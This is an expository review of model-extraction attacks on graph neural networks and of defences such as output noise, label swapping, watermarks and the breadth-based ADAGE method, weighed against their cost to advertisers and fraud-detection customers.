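# Protecting Graph Models from Extraction While Keeping Them Useful for Targeted Advertising and Fraud Detection

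## Graph models, model extraction and the tasks a defence must spare

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means training a copy of a machine-learning model on the original's answers to queries. Any company that sells access to a model over the internet runs this risk, because a copier uses the model in much the same way as an honest customer, by sending inputs and keeping the outputs. Graph neural networks (GNNs) make predictions about connected things, such as the users of a social network or accounts that send each other money. Their owners can make copying harder by distorting the answers, but honest customers receive the distorted answers too. These customers include advertisers looking for users similar to their existing buyers and fraud teams examining a few linked accounts.

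### How a graph neural network works

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. In a social network, the nodes are users and the edges are friendships. In a transaction graph, the nodes may be accounts and the edges payments. Each node also has features, a list of numbers that describes it, such as an account's age and balance. ACM, a graph used throughout this research, has 3,025 academic papers as its nodes and an edge between any two papers that share an author. Each paper has 1,870 features, and the model's task is to assign it to one of three classes.

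A GNN predicts something about a node by combining the node's features with those of its neighbours, and it does this in layers. Shen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, give the simplest version of a layer from GraphSAGE, a widely used design: the layer replaces each node's value with the mean of its own value and its neighbours' values. Suppose that an account has a value of 0.2 on some measure of suspicious activity, and that its three neighbours have values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. The layer computes:

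(0.2 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.7) / 4 = 2.6 / 4 = 0.65

The account looked harmless on its own, but after one layer its value is close to those of the accounts around it. Layers used in practice handle long lists of numbers rather than one, and they apply weights learnt in training. Designs also differ in how they treat neighbours. A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour, while a graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds the values up. In its simplest form, a GIN would give 2.6 in this example.

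A second layer repeats the operation on the new values. Each neighbour's value now reflects its own neighbours, so the node receives information from two steps away. Each further layer extends this reach by one step. The model's answer about one node therefore also contains information about the nodes around it.

Researchers distinguish two settings. In the transductive setting, the model is trained on one fixed graph and makes predictions about nodes in that graph. In the inductive setting, it can handle nodes it wasn't trained on, so customers can submit their own graphs. Shen and colleagues consider the inductive setting the realistic one for a service that customers use remotely. *CITED* (2026), which proposes giving GNNs a signature that identifies copies, uses the transductive setting and argues that it arises naturally in social networks and recommendation systems. Both settings seem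 plausible for the uses discussed below, since a social network holds its own graph, while a bank might send its transactions to an outside supplier.

### Copying a model through its answers

To copy a model, an attacker sends the service a set of nodes, with whatever features and edges it requires, and records each answer. The attacker then trains their own model on these pairs until its outputs come close to the recorded ones. Researchers call the original the target model and the copy the surrogate. The attacker does not need to see the target's weights, design or training data. *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who blends in with a network's normal users and queries the model as any client would.

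The attacker needs suitable inputs. Shen and colleagues assume a graph drawn from the same source as the target's training data, and they suggest that such graphs are widely available, even for fraud detection. This is more plausible for public social profiles than for bank transfers. However, they also show that an attacker who lacks the edges can reconstruct them from the features. On Citeseer, a citation graph, a copy of a GAT model reached 0.877 accuracy with the real edges and 0.879 with reconstructed ones.

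Two measures describe how good a copy is. Accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the target give the same answer, right or wrong. If the target classifies 90 of 100 accounts correctly, a surrogate might be correct on 85 and agree with the target on 88, because it has copied some of the target's mistakes. Its accuracy is 0.85 and its fidelity is 0.88.

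Which measure matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who plans to sell a rival service needs accuracy, while one who plans to study the target's weaknesses needs fidelity, so the copy must match the target even where the target is wrong. In practice the two measures rise together. Shen and colleagues found correlations of 0.957 to 0.988 between them across three target designs.

### What a paid service returns

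A service can return several kinds of answer about a node:

- **A label**, such as "fraudulent". Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, describe this as the most common output in practice.
- **Class probabilities**, such as 0.7 for fraudulent and 0.3 for legitimate.
- **An embedding**, the list of numbers with which the GNN represents the node. Customers use embeddings to build models of their own on top of the service.
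- **A two-dimensional projection**, which reduces the embedding to a pair of coordinates so that the customer can plot the node on a chart.

These outputs help a copier to different degrees because they carry different amounts of information. A label shows only which side of a boundary a node falls on, while probabilities also show how close the decision was. An embedding exposes the model's internal representation. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025), which covers large pre-trained graph models, notes that attackers can approximate the encoder (the part that turns nodes into embeddings) from returned embeddings alone. A projection starts from the same embedding but discards most of it.

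Shen and colleagues measured the difference on six public graphs. They trained each target on 20% of the nodes, let the attacker query another 30%, and tested both models on the remaining half. The table gives the accuracy of the target and its copies when both use GraphSAGE.

| Graph | Target | Copy from projections | Copy from probabilities | Copy from embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP (citations) | 0.858 | 0.708 | 0.810 | 0.827 |
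| Pubmed (citations) | 0.909 | 0.844 | 0.871 | 0.881 |
| Citeseer (citations) | 0.918 | 0.700 | 0.878 | 0.883 |
| Coauthor (researchers) | 0.956 | 0.832 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| ACM (papers) | 0.937 | 0.905 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| Amazon (co-purchases) | 0.937 | 0.733 | 0.899 | 0.925 |

Projections are clearly the weakest source on most graphs, although on ACM even they gave a copy within about three points of the target. Embeddings have a small advantage over probabilities, but not in every case. When the target on ACM was a GAT, probabilities produced the better copy, at 0.914 against 0.874.

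The evidence on labels is less clear. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (Wen, Wang and Huang, 2026) explains that a full set of probabilities reveals more about the target's decision boundary than the top label alone. On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules that are each classified as a whole graph, the attacker's copy reached an accuracy of 0.765 when trained on probabilities and 0.735 when trained on labels.

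Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran twelve attacks under common conditions in their benchmark, *GraphIP-Bench*, and found that the effect of the choice of output varies a great deal between graphs. For a fixed number of queries, this choice changed fidelity by at most 1.7 percentage points on the citation graph Cora, but by up to 21 points on Computers, a co-purchase graph. On RomanEmpire, where most edges join nodes of different classes, returning only labels helped the attacker in one test, raising fidelity from 63.1% to 71.6%. They attribute this to noise in the target's probabilities, which had misled the surrogate. An owner therefore cannot rely on withholding probabilities to stop a copier.

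### How few answers a copier needs

Research on copying GNNs began in 2019 with *Adversarial Model Extraction on Graph Neural Networks*, a preliminary study by DeFazio and Ramesh (2020). Their attacker controlled a small neighbourhood of the graph, repeatedly altered its features and edges, and recorded how the target's outputs changed. With neighbourhoods averaging 46 nodes, or 1.7% of Cora, the surrogates reached an average fidelity of 0.77, which rose to around 0.8 with more samples. DeFazio and Ramesh conceded that such alterations would look highly suspicious to the owner.

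Wu and colleagues followed with the first systematic study. They defined seven types of attacker by how much each knew about the nodes' features, the edges and a separate graph of the same kind. The copied models matched the target on 84% to 89% of inputs. Shen and colleagues then extended the attacks to inductive models.

An attacker can extract a model with few queries. Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2026), in *ADAGE*, collected answers for 226 nodes of ACM, about 7% of the graph, from targets with accuracies between 88% and 97%. They tried four GNN designs and three outputs (probabilities, embeddings and projections), and the surrogate's accuracy was above 83% in eleven of the twelve combinations. In the other, the surrogate copied a Graph Transformer, a newer design, through its embeddings and reached about 79%.

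Later attacks need even fewer queries. Podhajski and colleagues reached 91% accuracy on a graph of physics researchers with 100 queries that returned only labels, whereas the best earlier method needed about 5,000 queries and richer outputs. They saved queries by preparing most of the surrogate without querying the target, then choosing 100 nodes that represented the full range of the attacker's data.

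In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the strongest attacks exceeded 90% fidelity on most of ten graphs, using roughly a quarter to a half as many queries as the graph has nodes. Even 54 queries on Cora gave 68.5% fidelity. A simple query cap low enough to prevent this would also turn away many honest customers.

### Why owners defend their models

The most direct motive for extracting a model is money. Training a good GNN takes data, computing power and expertise, and Wu and colleagues note that owners commonly treat the trained model as intellectual property and license it for a fee. A customer with a working copy can stop paying for queries and offer the same service to others at little cost.

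The other motive is security. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a stolen fraud detector exposes the decision boundaries that criminals would need to know to evade it. With a faithful copy on their own computer, they could try variations of a transaction until one passed. The real service would receive none of these queries, so it could not notice them.

These are arguments about risk, because in the experiments described above the researchers acted as both owner and thief, using public benchmark graphs. Still, the attacks require so few resources that the owner of a valuable model has good reason to take them seriously.

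### The tasks a defence must spare

Many honest uses of a GNN concern only one part of a graph. Researchers describe these localised tasks in terms of communities, which are groups of nodes more densely linked to each other than to the rest of the graph. Xu and colleagues give the example of social-network users who grew up in the same state and attended the same high school. Query breadth, written τ, is the share of the graph's communities that a customer's queries have touched so far. A customer who has touched 30 of 300 communities has a τ of 0.1.

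An algorithm finds these communities, and they may not match what an advertiser or a bank would call a group. On ACM, Xu and colleagues divided a training graph of about 605 papers into 300 communities, an average of about two papers each.

Targeted advertising is one of the localised tasks. An advertiser wants to reach users who resemble its existing customers. Xu and colleagues cite Facebook's lookalike audiences, a product built for this purpose. If the service returns embeddings, the advertiser can search for users whose embeddings are close to those of its customers. Noise that moves each embedding only slightly may still change which users are nearest, so the advertiser pays to reach the wrong people.

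Fraud detection is the other task a defence must spare. An analyst who suspects an account looks at the accounts it trades with and the pattern of payments among them. A GNN is useful for this because it can flag an account based on its neighbours even when nothing about the account itself stands out, as with the account whose value is 0.2 in the worked example. If a defence swaps the label on such an account, the bank either lets a fraudulent payment through or blocks an innocent customer.

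Xu and colleagues require a defence to penalise the diverse queries that help an attacker, without harming the model's predictions for a customer who is targeting a group of similar users or looking for fraud in localised transaction behaviour. This is a sensible standard, but they test it only indirectly. Their experiments used citation, co-author and co-purchase graphs, with randomly chosen communities standing in for the advertiser's audience and the analyst's accounts.

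### Three positions on defence

Some researchers propose leaving the model's answers undistorted and proving theft afterwards. The owner either trains a watermark into the model, a hidden behaviour that should reappear in any copy, or relies on a signature like the one *CITED* proposes. This does little harm to honest customers, but Wen and colleagues object that the thief already has the copy by the time the owner identifies it.

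Xu and colleagues propose ADAGE, which distorts the answers to a customer more as the breadth of the customer's queries (τ) rises. Wen and colleagues propose GraphRP, which keeps no record of past queries and alters an answer when the structure of the submitted graph looks unlike the training data.

The disagreement is over how honest customers and thieves query the model, and how to measure utility loss. Distorting by breadth spares advertisers and fraud teams only if their queries stay within a few communities, and it stops thieves only if making a good copy requires querying many. Distorting by unfamiliarity depends on honest customers sending graphs that resemble the training data and on thieves being unable to do so. Utility loss is how much worse the defended model serves an honest customer than the undefended one. Average accuracy may barely change even when the model becomes considerably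 worse at ranking similar users or detecting a rare fraud.

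## Leaving answers undistorted: what noise costs and what tracing copies offers

Adding the same amount of noise to everyone's answers is likely to hurt honest customers more than copiers. A customer such as a bank acts on answers one at a time, so a single wrong label can do harm. A copier trains a surrogate model on hundreds or thousands of answers, and training tends to average out random errors.

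People who accept this argument would rather return accurate answers and prove afterwards that a rival's model is a copy. Their case assumes that noise gives too little protection to justify the accuracy it removes, and that owners can reliably recognise copies. The first claim has much stronger evidence than the second.

### Why weak noise does not stop a copier

Suppose that a model gives a node probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for three classes. Before returning them, the owner adds a random number to each, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. Most of these numbers lie between -0.1 and 0.1. The top label changes only if the noise closes the gap of 0.50 between the first two classes. The difference between two independent noise values has a standard deviation of:

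0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.071

The gap is about seven times as wide as this (0.50 / 0.071 ≈ 7.1), so noise large enough to close it occurs about once in a trillion answers. A copier who keeps only the top label gets practically the same training data as before.

Noise of this size changes some labels. If the probabilities are 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10, the top two classes are only 0.06 apart, and the noise swaps them about 20% of the time. A confident model gives few answers with close calls like this, so they hinder a copier little. However, a fraud analyst may ask about borderline accounts most often.

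Noise also harms customers who rank nodes, even if no label changes. Suppose an advertiser wants the users most likely to buy a product, and the model scores two of them at 0.91 and 0.90. The same noise reverses their order about 44% of the time. Weak noise can therefore put an advertiser's list in the wrong order without changing the labels a copier collects.

Experiments support the first half of this reasoning. In *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) added Gaussian noise to the answers of a GIN model trained on the ACM graph of papers. Without noise, the target model's accuracy was 0.890, and a GIN surrogate trained on its embeddings reached 0.842. Noise affected the surrogate's accuracy only marginally, and the surrogate remained useful even when the noise had a high standard deviation. Shen and colleagues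 had earlier found much the same.

The training method may help explain this result. The surrogate is given a copy of the graph with some features hidden and some edges removed, and is trained to match the target's answers for the original graph. It is also trained to keep each node's embedding distinct from those of other nodes. A surrogate trained to cope with missing features and edges can probably cope with some noise in the answers too.

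This older evidence comes from one graph and one target design, and the test measured the damage to the copy but not to honest customers. For the effect on customers, Podhajski and colleagues rely on earlier research into other kinds of model, which found that random noise makes a service less useful to them.

### What strong noise and swapped labels cost

An owner could raise the noise until it does change labels. With a standard deviation of 5, the class that had a probability of 0.70 in the first example comes out on top only about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for a blind guess among three classes. A copier would need an enormous number of answers to learn anything from this service, but no honest customer would pay for it.

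Swapping labels at random is a more direct method, and the harm it does is easy to calculate. Suppose a bank checks 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are fraudulent, and the model labels every one correctly. If the model's owner then swaps 10% of the labels, the bank misses 10 frauds and receives 1,080 fraud alerts, of which 990 (about 92%) are about legitimate accounts.

The copier loses much less. Suppose its data includes 11 similar accounts that the target would give the same label. If the surrogate followed the majority, it would learn the wrong label only if the owner had swapped at least six of the 11 labels. With a swap rate of 10%, this happens about three times in 10,000. Training a real surrogate has a similar effect, because a single set of weights has to fit many similar nodes.

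Swapped answers should hurt a copier most when queries are scarce, because there are fewer answers to average over. But Podhajski and colleagues report that their 2025 attack, which learns from a small number of labels, remains effective against a model with an extraction defence.

### Twelve defences under the same conditions

The broadest comparison of defences comes from Zhao and colleagues. Besides the twelve attacks, their benchmark includes twelve defences. Five of these aim to prove ownership, and the other seven limit what a copier can learn from the answers:

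- Two add Gaussian noise to the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The standard deviation is 0.05 in the weak version and 0.20 in the strong one.
- Two reduce the precision of the answer. One rounds each score to two bits, which allows only four possible values, and the other returns only the top label.
- PRADA measures the distances between queries and looks for patterns that suggest extraction.
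- Adaptive misinformation gives misleading answers to queries that look suspicious.
- Gradient redirection chooses distortions that push a copier's training in the wrong direction.

Zhao and colleagues adapted the last three to graphs from research on image classifiers. They applied all seven to the same kind of target, a small graph convolutional network (GCN, a standard design), and averaged the results over three training runs. They also ran every attack against every defended model. This matters because rounding, for example, might defeat an attack that needs exact probabilities but do nothing against one that uses only labels.

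The table compares the target's accuracy, in percent, with and without five of these defences.

| Graph | No defence | Weak noise | Strong noise | Two-bit rounding | PRADA | Adaptive misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.4 | 79.4 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 40.2 | 41.0 |
| CiteSeer | 67.8 | 67.6 | 66.3 | 53.9 | 69.3 | 39.8 |
| PubMed | 78.0 | 77.9 | 75.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 44.1 |
| Computers | 44.6 | 44.0 | 37.6 | 36.1 | 46.0 | 28.0 |
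| Photo | 90.1 | 89.1 | 90.7 | 90.4 | 87.0 | 46.3 |
| CoauthorCS | 87.4 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 87.5 | 75.0 | 52.4 |
| CoauthorPhysics | 89.3 | 89.4 | 89.1 | 90.2 | 83.4 | 59.0 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 37.7 | 37.7 | 37.8 | 30.2 | 37.0 | 19.9 |
| RomanEmpire | 42.8 | 42.7 | 40.6 | 35.2 | 19.7 | 22.5 |
| AmazonRatings | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.2 | 39.4 | 41.8 | 33.9 |

Two rows should be read with caution. Returning only the top label cannot change a model's accuracy, so differences between training runs must explain why accuracy under this defence rose from 90.1% to 95.5% on Photo and fell from 44.6% to 34.8% on Computers. On Computers, the undefended model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 22.4 points across only three runs, so the seven-point loss under strong noise is weak evidence of the defence's effect.

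On the other graphs, Gaussian noise lowered accuracy by at most about two points. The scale of the logits helps explain why. Probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20 correspond to logits that differ by about 1.25, and even the strong noise would reverse their order only about five times in a million. Noise this weak leaves the labels intact for the copier as well. Accuracy also doesn't measure harm to customers who rank nodes, so these figures may understate an advertiser's loss.

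Zhao and colleagues found that two-bit rounding was the only simple change to the output that substantially reduced the fidelity of copies. Adding noise and returning only the top label did not. Rounding also lowered accuracy by 6 points on Cora, 14 on CiteSeer and about 8 on both OGBN-Arxiv and RomanEmpire. If the four permitted values are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, then probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40 both become 0.33, and neither the copier nor the customer can tell which class the model scored higher.

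PRADA and adaptive misinformation reduced the fidelity of copies the most, but they also harmed the service the most. Adaptive misinformation lowered accuracy on every graph, by 8 to 44 points. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to honest queries that resemble suspicious ones and so receive misleading answers. PRADA did not lower accuracy on PubMed but lowered it by 39 points on Cora. An owner could not have predicted this difference from the type of data, because both are citation graphs in which most edges join papers of the same class.

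Only 29% of the edges in RomanEmpire, a graph built from Wikipedia text, join nodes of the same class. This low homophily makes it a useful test because fraud graphs may share it, since a fraudulent account can have mostly legitimate neighbours. PRADA and adaptive misinformation each cut accuracy on RomanEmpire by around half, from 42.8% to 19.7% and 22.5% respectively.

These losses may not carry over to a real fraud service. A GCN is a poor choice for RomanEmpire, where an undefended GraphSAGE model with a larger hidden layer reached 77.5%, so a sensible owner would deploy that instead. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a detector tuned on images, or on graphs where neighbours are alike, will recognise honest queries on other kinds of data.

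Overall, the distortions that clearly hindered copying also made answers less accurate for honest customers. This is good evidence against the methods in the benchmark, but not against every possible distortion. Zhao and colleagues see room for detectors that protect as well with far smaller drawbacks. They leave open the question of defences that adapt over a sequence of queries, which would include Xu and colleagues' method of adding more noise as queries become broader.

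### Watermarks and what survives in a copy

To watermark a model, the owner adds unusual inputs, called triggers, to the training data and trains the model to give them labels the owner has chosen. A trigger might be a node with a rare combination of features. Honest customers are unlikely to send one, so the watermark should seldom affect their answers. If the owner suspects that a rival is selling a copy, they send the triggers to the rival's service and count how often it returns the chosen labels.

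The benchmark covers four watermarks:

- RandomWM uses a randomly generated graph as its trigger.
- BackdoorWM borrows its method from backdoor attacks, in which someone trains a model to misbehave on a secret signal.
- SurviveWM is meant to persist through extraction.
- ImperceptibleWM is meant to be hard to notice and unique to its owner.

The fifth ownership method, Integrity, uses a fingerprint. The owner records how the model responds to certain queries and checks whether the suspect model responds the same way.

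The next table gives each method's median loss of accuracy across seven graphs, compared with an undefended model of the same design. The other columns cover the Computers graph, where attackers sent roughly one query for every four nodes. Verification is the share of the owner's checks that gave the result expected of a marked model.

| Method | Median accuracy cost (points) | Median fidelity of copies (%) | Verification on the target (%) | Verification on copies (%) |
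|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorWM | 3.27 | 71.1 | 100 | 59.2 |
| RandomWM | 3.93 | 85.3 | 100 | 14.7 |
| SurviveWM | 0.13 | 74.6 | 100 | 10.0 |
| ImperceptibleWM | 1.65 | 84.3 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Integrity | 1.93 | 49.1 | 100 | 48.0 |

The median loss from watermarking, 0.13 to 3.93 points, is much smaller than the losses from PRADA and adaptive misinformation. It is not clearly smaller than the loss from Gaussian noise, but a watermark leaves the order of the scores mostly unchanged, which is valuable to an advertiser.

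The medians also hide some bad results. On PubMed, SurviveWM left the model with an F1 score of 25.3%, while the other four methods left it between 73.8% and 77.0%. F1 combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its positive labels that are right. An owner would need to test a watermark on their own data, because a method that typically does little harm can still ruin a model.

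The larger problem, shown in the last column, is that three of the four watermarks almost vanished from the copies, although all four verified perfectly on the protected model. Computers has ten classes, so an unrelated model would match about one trigger in ten by luck if the chosen labels were evenly spread. Rates of 10.0% and 14.7% are therefore very weak evidence of theft. BackdoorWM did much better, at 59.2%.

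The watermarks fade because copiers mostly send ordinary queries. If those queries include no triggers, the surrogate's training data may not contain the secret behaviour, so the surrogate is unlikely to learn it. A copy can therefore match the target on most normal inputs and still fail the ownership test. In the clearest example, ImperceptibleWM, copies matched the target on 84.3% of inputs but retained none of the watermark.

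Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of queries and the type of output across nine settings on RomanEmpire, and BackdoorWM's verification rate on copies never rose above 5.9%. When they repeated the tests of SurviveWM and BackdoorWM under the conditions of the original papers, both lost evidence again. In a separate set of runs, SurviveWM verified at only 11% on the protected Computers model itself, so an owner might struggle to identify even their own model.

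Integrity's 48.0% is harder to judge because its value as evidence depends on how often an independently developed model would match the fingerprint. If two independent models of the same data usually agree on half of these queries, a score of 48% is not evidence of copying.

Even a durable watermark would help only in some cases, because tracing starts after the theft. How much this delay matters depends on the thief's motive. A company that sells a copied model has to offer it to the public, where the owner can test it and perhaps sue. That risk may deter a business with a reputation to protect. Criminals who copy a fraud detector to find its blind spots have no reason to let anyone else query it, so the owner would have nothing to test.

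The argument for leaving answers undistorted therefore rests more on the drawbacks of indiscriminate noise than on the benefits of watermarks. An owner who leaves answers undistorted keeps customers satisfied but should not expect to catch most copiers with the watermarks in this benchmark.

### Can better-chosen noise spare honest customers?

Someone who still favours noise for every customer can reply that these tests used crude noise, with the same standard deviation for every answer. The owner could instead fit the noise to each answer, for example by scaling it to the gap between the top two scores, so that confident answers receive more noise and close ones less.

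Suppose the owner sets the standard deviation of the noise to one fifth of the gap between the top two probabilities. For probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20 it would be 0.10, and for 0.48 and 0.42 it would be 0.012. In both cases the noise would swap the top two classes only about twice in 10,000 answers. A bank that uses only labels would therefore be almost unaffected, even on the borderline accounts that fixed noise mislabeled.

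The copier could also rely on the labels, so this noise can remove only the extra information that probabilities carry beyond the label. That information's value to a copier varies widely between graphs, as the earlier results on output types show, and the owner could get much the same protection by returning only labels. The noise would still harm advertisers, because they need accurate scores to rank users, and the most confident scores would now be the noisiest.

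Noise obstructs a copier who uses labels only if it changes those labels. Raising the standard deviation to 0.55 times the gap would swap the top two classes in about 10% of answers. For a fraud model with two classes, this would again give the bank 990 false alarms. Calibrating the noise lets the owner choose the error rate and spread the errors evenly over easy and hard cases, but the bank and the copier still receive the same errors.

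If the owner draws new noise for each answer, a copier can reduce the noise by sending the same query several times and averaging the results. The standard deviation of the average falls with the square root of the number of answers, so sending each query nine times divides it by three. In this example, that cuts the share of swapped labels from 10% to less than one in 10,000. Paying for nine times as many queries is a deterrent when an attack needs thousands of them, but an attack that needs 100 would still require only 900. An honest customer who wants a dependable answer also has to pay for nine queries instead of one.

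The owner can stop the copier from averaging out the noise through repeated queries by storing the noise and returning the same distorted answer each time. But the copier can still average over similar nodes during training, and if the bank gets a wrong answer about an account, it can't correct it by asking again.

Gradient redirection is a more promising defence because its distortions are not random and so may not average out. When a copier trains a surrogate on the model's answers, each answer pushes the surrogate's weights in some direction. The owner estimates that direction using a stand-in surrogate, then looks for a limited change to the answer's probabilities that would push the weights towards a worse model. In principle, this could make the copy much worse while barely affecting someone who reads the answer directly.

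In tests by Zhao and colleagues, gradient redirection kept accuracy within one point of the undefended model on eight of the ten graphs, including RomanEmpire. On Photo, however, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 66.6%, a much larger change than the variation between training runs would suggest. Photo links products that Amazon customers buy together, which makes it one of the closest graphs in the benchmark to a commercial recommendation service. The results on protection are less encouraging, because Zhao and colleagues single out two-bit rounding, PRADA and adaptive misinformation for reducing the fidelity of copies, but not gradient redirection.

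## Distorting answers more as a customer's queries spread

Fixed noise degrades answers for a bank as much as for someone copying the model, because the owner adds it without regard to who is asking. ADAGE, which Xu and colleagues presented at the security conference ASIA CCS in June 2026, adjusts the distortion based on each customer's past queries. A new customer receives almost exact answers. As the customer's queries reach more of the graph's communities, the answers get worse, until they are useless for training a copy.

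ADAGE never classifies a customer as honest or dishonest. It measures query breadth (τ) and applies the penalty for that breadth.

### An earlier defence for image models

ADAGE adapts a defence for encoders that turn photographs into embeddings. Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023) observed in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* that the embeddings of images from any one task, such as reading house numbers, cluster in a small part of the embedding space. A thief who wants an encoder that works for every task needs to cover much more of that space.

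B4B measures coverage by hashing embeddings into 4,096 buckets, with similar embeddings sharing a bucket. Customers who sent 50,000 images for an ordinary task filled fewer than 30% of the buckets, while a thief sending varied photographs from ImageNet filled 80% after about 100,000 queries. B4B adds very little noise at low coverage and raises the noise's standard deviation to 1 at 80% coverage. At about half that noise level, the models that customers built on the embeddings did no better than guessing.

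This defence protected encoders well in most tests. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, it lowered an honest customer's accuracy only from 90.41% to 90.24%. It cut the accuracy of a copy trained on 50,000 answers from 65.2% to 35.7%, and that of a copy trained on 100,000 from 68.1% to 12.0%. The extra queries made the copy worse, when they would usually improve it, because they raised the thief's coverage, which made the defence add more noise. Protection was weaker on the easiest task, recognising items of clothing, where copies still reached about 70% accuracy, compared with about 89% without the defence.

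Xu and colleagues kept the noise formula but replaced the buckets with graph communities. They also tested a different kind of honest customer. In the B4B experiments, honest customers worked on separate image datasets, each with its own purpose. In the ADAGE experiments, an honest customer queried a randomly chosen community from the same graph as the attacker.

### Finding the communities

ADAGE uses the Louvain method, which a group in Louvain-la-Neuve, Belgium, published in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (2008). The method looks for the division of a graph with the highest modularity, a score that compares the number of edges inside communities with the number that chance would produce. For a graph with m edges:

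Q = sum over all communities of [ L/m − (D/2m)² ]

L is the number of edges inside a community, and D is the sum of its nodes' degrees (the number of edges each node has). The first term is the share of all edges that lie inside the community. The second term is the share that would lie there if every node kept its degree but the edges joined nodes at random.

Take two triangles with a single edge between them, which makes seven edges in total. Each triangle has three edges inside it and degrees of 2, 2 and 3, so D is 7. Treating the triangles as two communities gives:

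Q = 2 × [ 3/7 − (7/14)² ] = 2 × (0.429 − 0.25) ≈ 0.36

Putting all six nodes in one community gives a score of 0, so the division into triangles is better.

Checking every possible division of a large graph would take far too long. Louvain instead starts with each node in its own community and moves nodes one at a time into whichever neighbouring community raises modularity most. When no move helps, it merges each community into a single node and repeats the process on the smaller graph, stopping when no further change raises modularity. Xu and colleagues chose it partly for its speed. They also tried an older, slower method on ACM. Copies trained on the defended probabilities scored 38% to 40% with that method and 30% to 37% with Louvain, so the defence doesn't depend on one algorithm.

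Louvain puts each node in exactly one community. This is the most popular form of community detection, according to the Louvain group's retrospective, *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (2023). Single membership fits social networks imperfectly because most people belong to several groups, such as a family, a workplace and a sports club. An advertiser trying to reach the sports club's members may find them spread across many communities built around workplaces.

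The Louvain algorithm normally determines how many communities to return, but Xu and colleagues set this number, K, themselves. They tried several values and chose the one that gave the largest relative difference in breadth between an attacker and an honest task. On ACM this was 300, although the other values they tried also separated the two clearly. An owner who wanted to tune K this way would have to guess how attackers and honest customers would query the service.

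### Measuring a customer's breadth

Before offering the service, the owner computes the centre of each community by averaging the embeddings of its nodes. For every query that arrives, ADAGE then does the following:

1. It computes the embedding of the queried node.
2. It measures the distance from that embedding to each of the K centres and picks the nearest.
3. It adds that community to I, the set of communities this customer has reached, unless it is already there.
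4. It calculates τ = |I|/K, where |I| is the number of communities in the set.
5. It distorts the answer by an amount that depends on τ, and returns it.

If a customer's first ten queries on ACM are nearest to seven different centres, τ is 7/300, or about 0.023. An eleventh query nearest to one of those seven leaves τ unchanged. The number of queries has no effect by itself, so a customer could send thousands of queries about one community and still get nearly exact answers.

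ADAGE uses embeddings here because a customer's graph is separate from the training graph, so no edges connect the queried node to any of the communities. τ therefore measures how widely queries spread in the model's embedding space, which may differ from how widely they spread in the graph. Training a classifier tends to move the embeddings of same-class nodes closer together, so two accounts that trade with each other could have different nearest communities if one looks fraudulent and the other doesn't.

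The defence needs little extra computation, adding between 1% and 3.4% to the total running time on ACM. Comparing a query with the centres took less than 0.01 milliseconds, and about 0.06 milliseconds with about 50,000 communities. The owner has to store which communities each customer has already reached in order to recognise a new one, so Xu and colleagues can't be quite right that it needs to store only one number per customer, the current breadth. Storage is still not an obstacle, because a yes-or-no mark for each of 300 communities takes only 38 bytes.

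### From breadth to distortion

The form of the penalty depends on what the service returns. If it returns class probabilities, ADAGE sometimes swaps the probability of the predicted class with that of a randomly chosen class. Xu and colleagues rejected noise for this case because, as with fixed noise, a moderate amount rarely changes the top label. The probability of a swap is:

ρ = 1 / (1 + exp(η × (1 − 2τ)))

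The setting η controls how sharply the curve rises, and it is 10 in all the experiments. At a breadth of 0.2, the exponent is 10 × 0.6 = 6. Since e⁶ is about 403, the probability of a swap is 1/404, or 0.25%.

If the service returns embeddings, ADAGE adds Gaussian noise to every number in the embedding. The standard deviation follows the formula from B4B:

σ = λ × (exp(ln(α/λ) × τ/β) − 1)

Here α is the noise level that the owner considers strong enough to stop copying, and β is the breadth at which the noise should reach it. The small number λ keeps the curve almost flat near zero. For ACM the settings are α = 1, β = 0.4 and λ = 10⁻⁶, and the formula then comes to almost exactly:

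σ ≈ 10^(15τ − 6)

At a breadth of 0.2, this gives 0.001. Each new community raises the noise by about 12%, so thirty new communities multiply it by about 32. For two-dimensional projections, ADAGE adds the same noise to the embedding before projecting it.

The table applies both formulas to ACM. The last column uses the earlier example of a bank that checks 10,000 accounts, 100 of them fraudulent. The published algorithm can pick the predicted class itself as the random class, which leaves the label unchanged. With two classes this happens half the time, so the share of wrong labels is half the swap probability.

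| Breadth (τ) | Communities reached | Swap probability | Noise in embeddings (σ) | False fraud alerts per 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 0.03% | 0.00003 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 0.25% | 0.001 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 1.8% | 0.03 | 89 |
| 0.4 | 120 | 11.9% | 1 | 590 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 50% | 32 | 2,475 |

Up to a breadth of 0.2, the distortion is negligible for most purposes. Between 0.3 and 0.4, the service goes from slightly impaired to nearly unusable, and the customer may not notice because a swapped answer looks as confident as a correct one. For example, a fraud score of 0.95 becomes 0.05.

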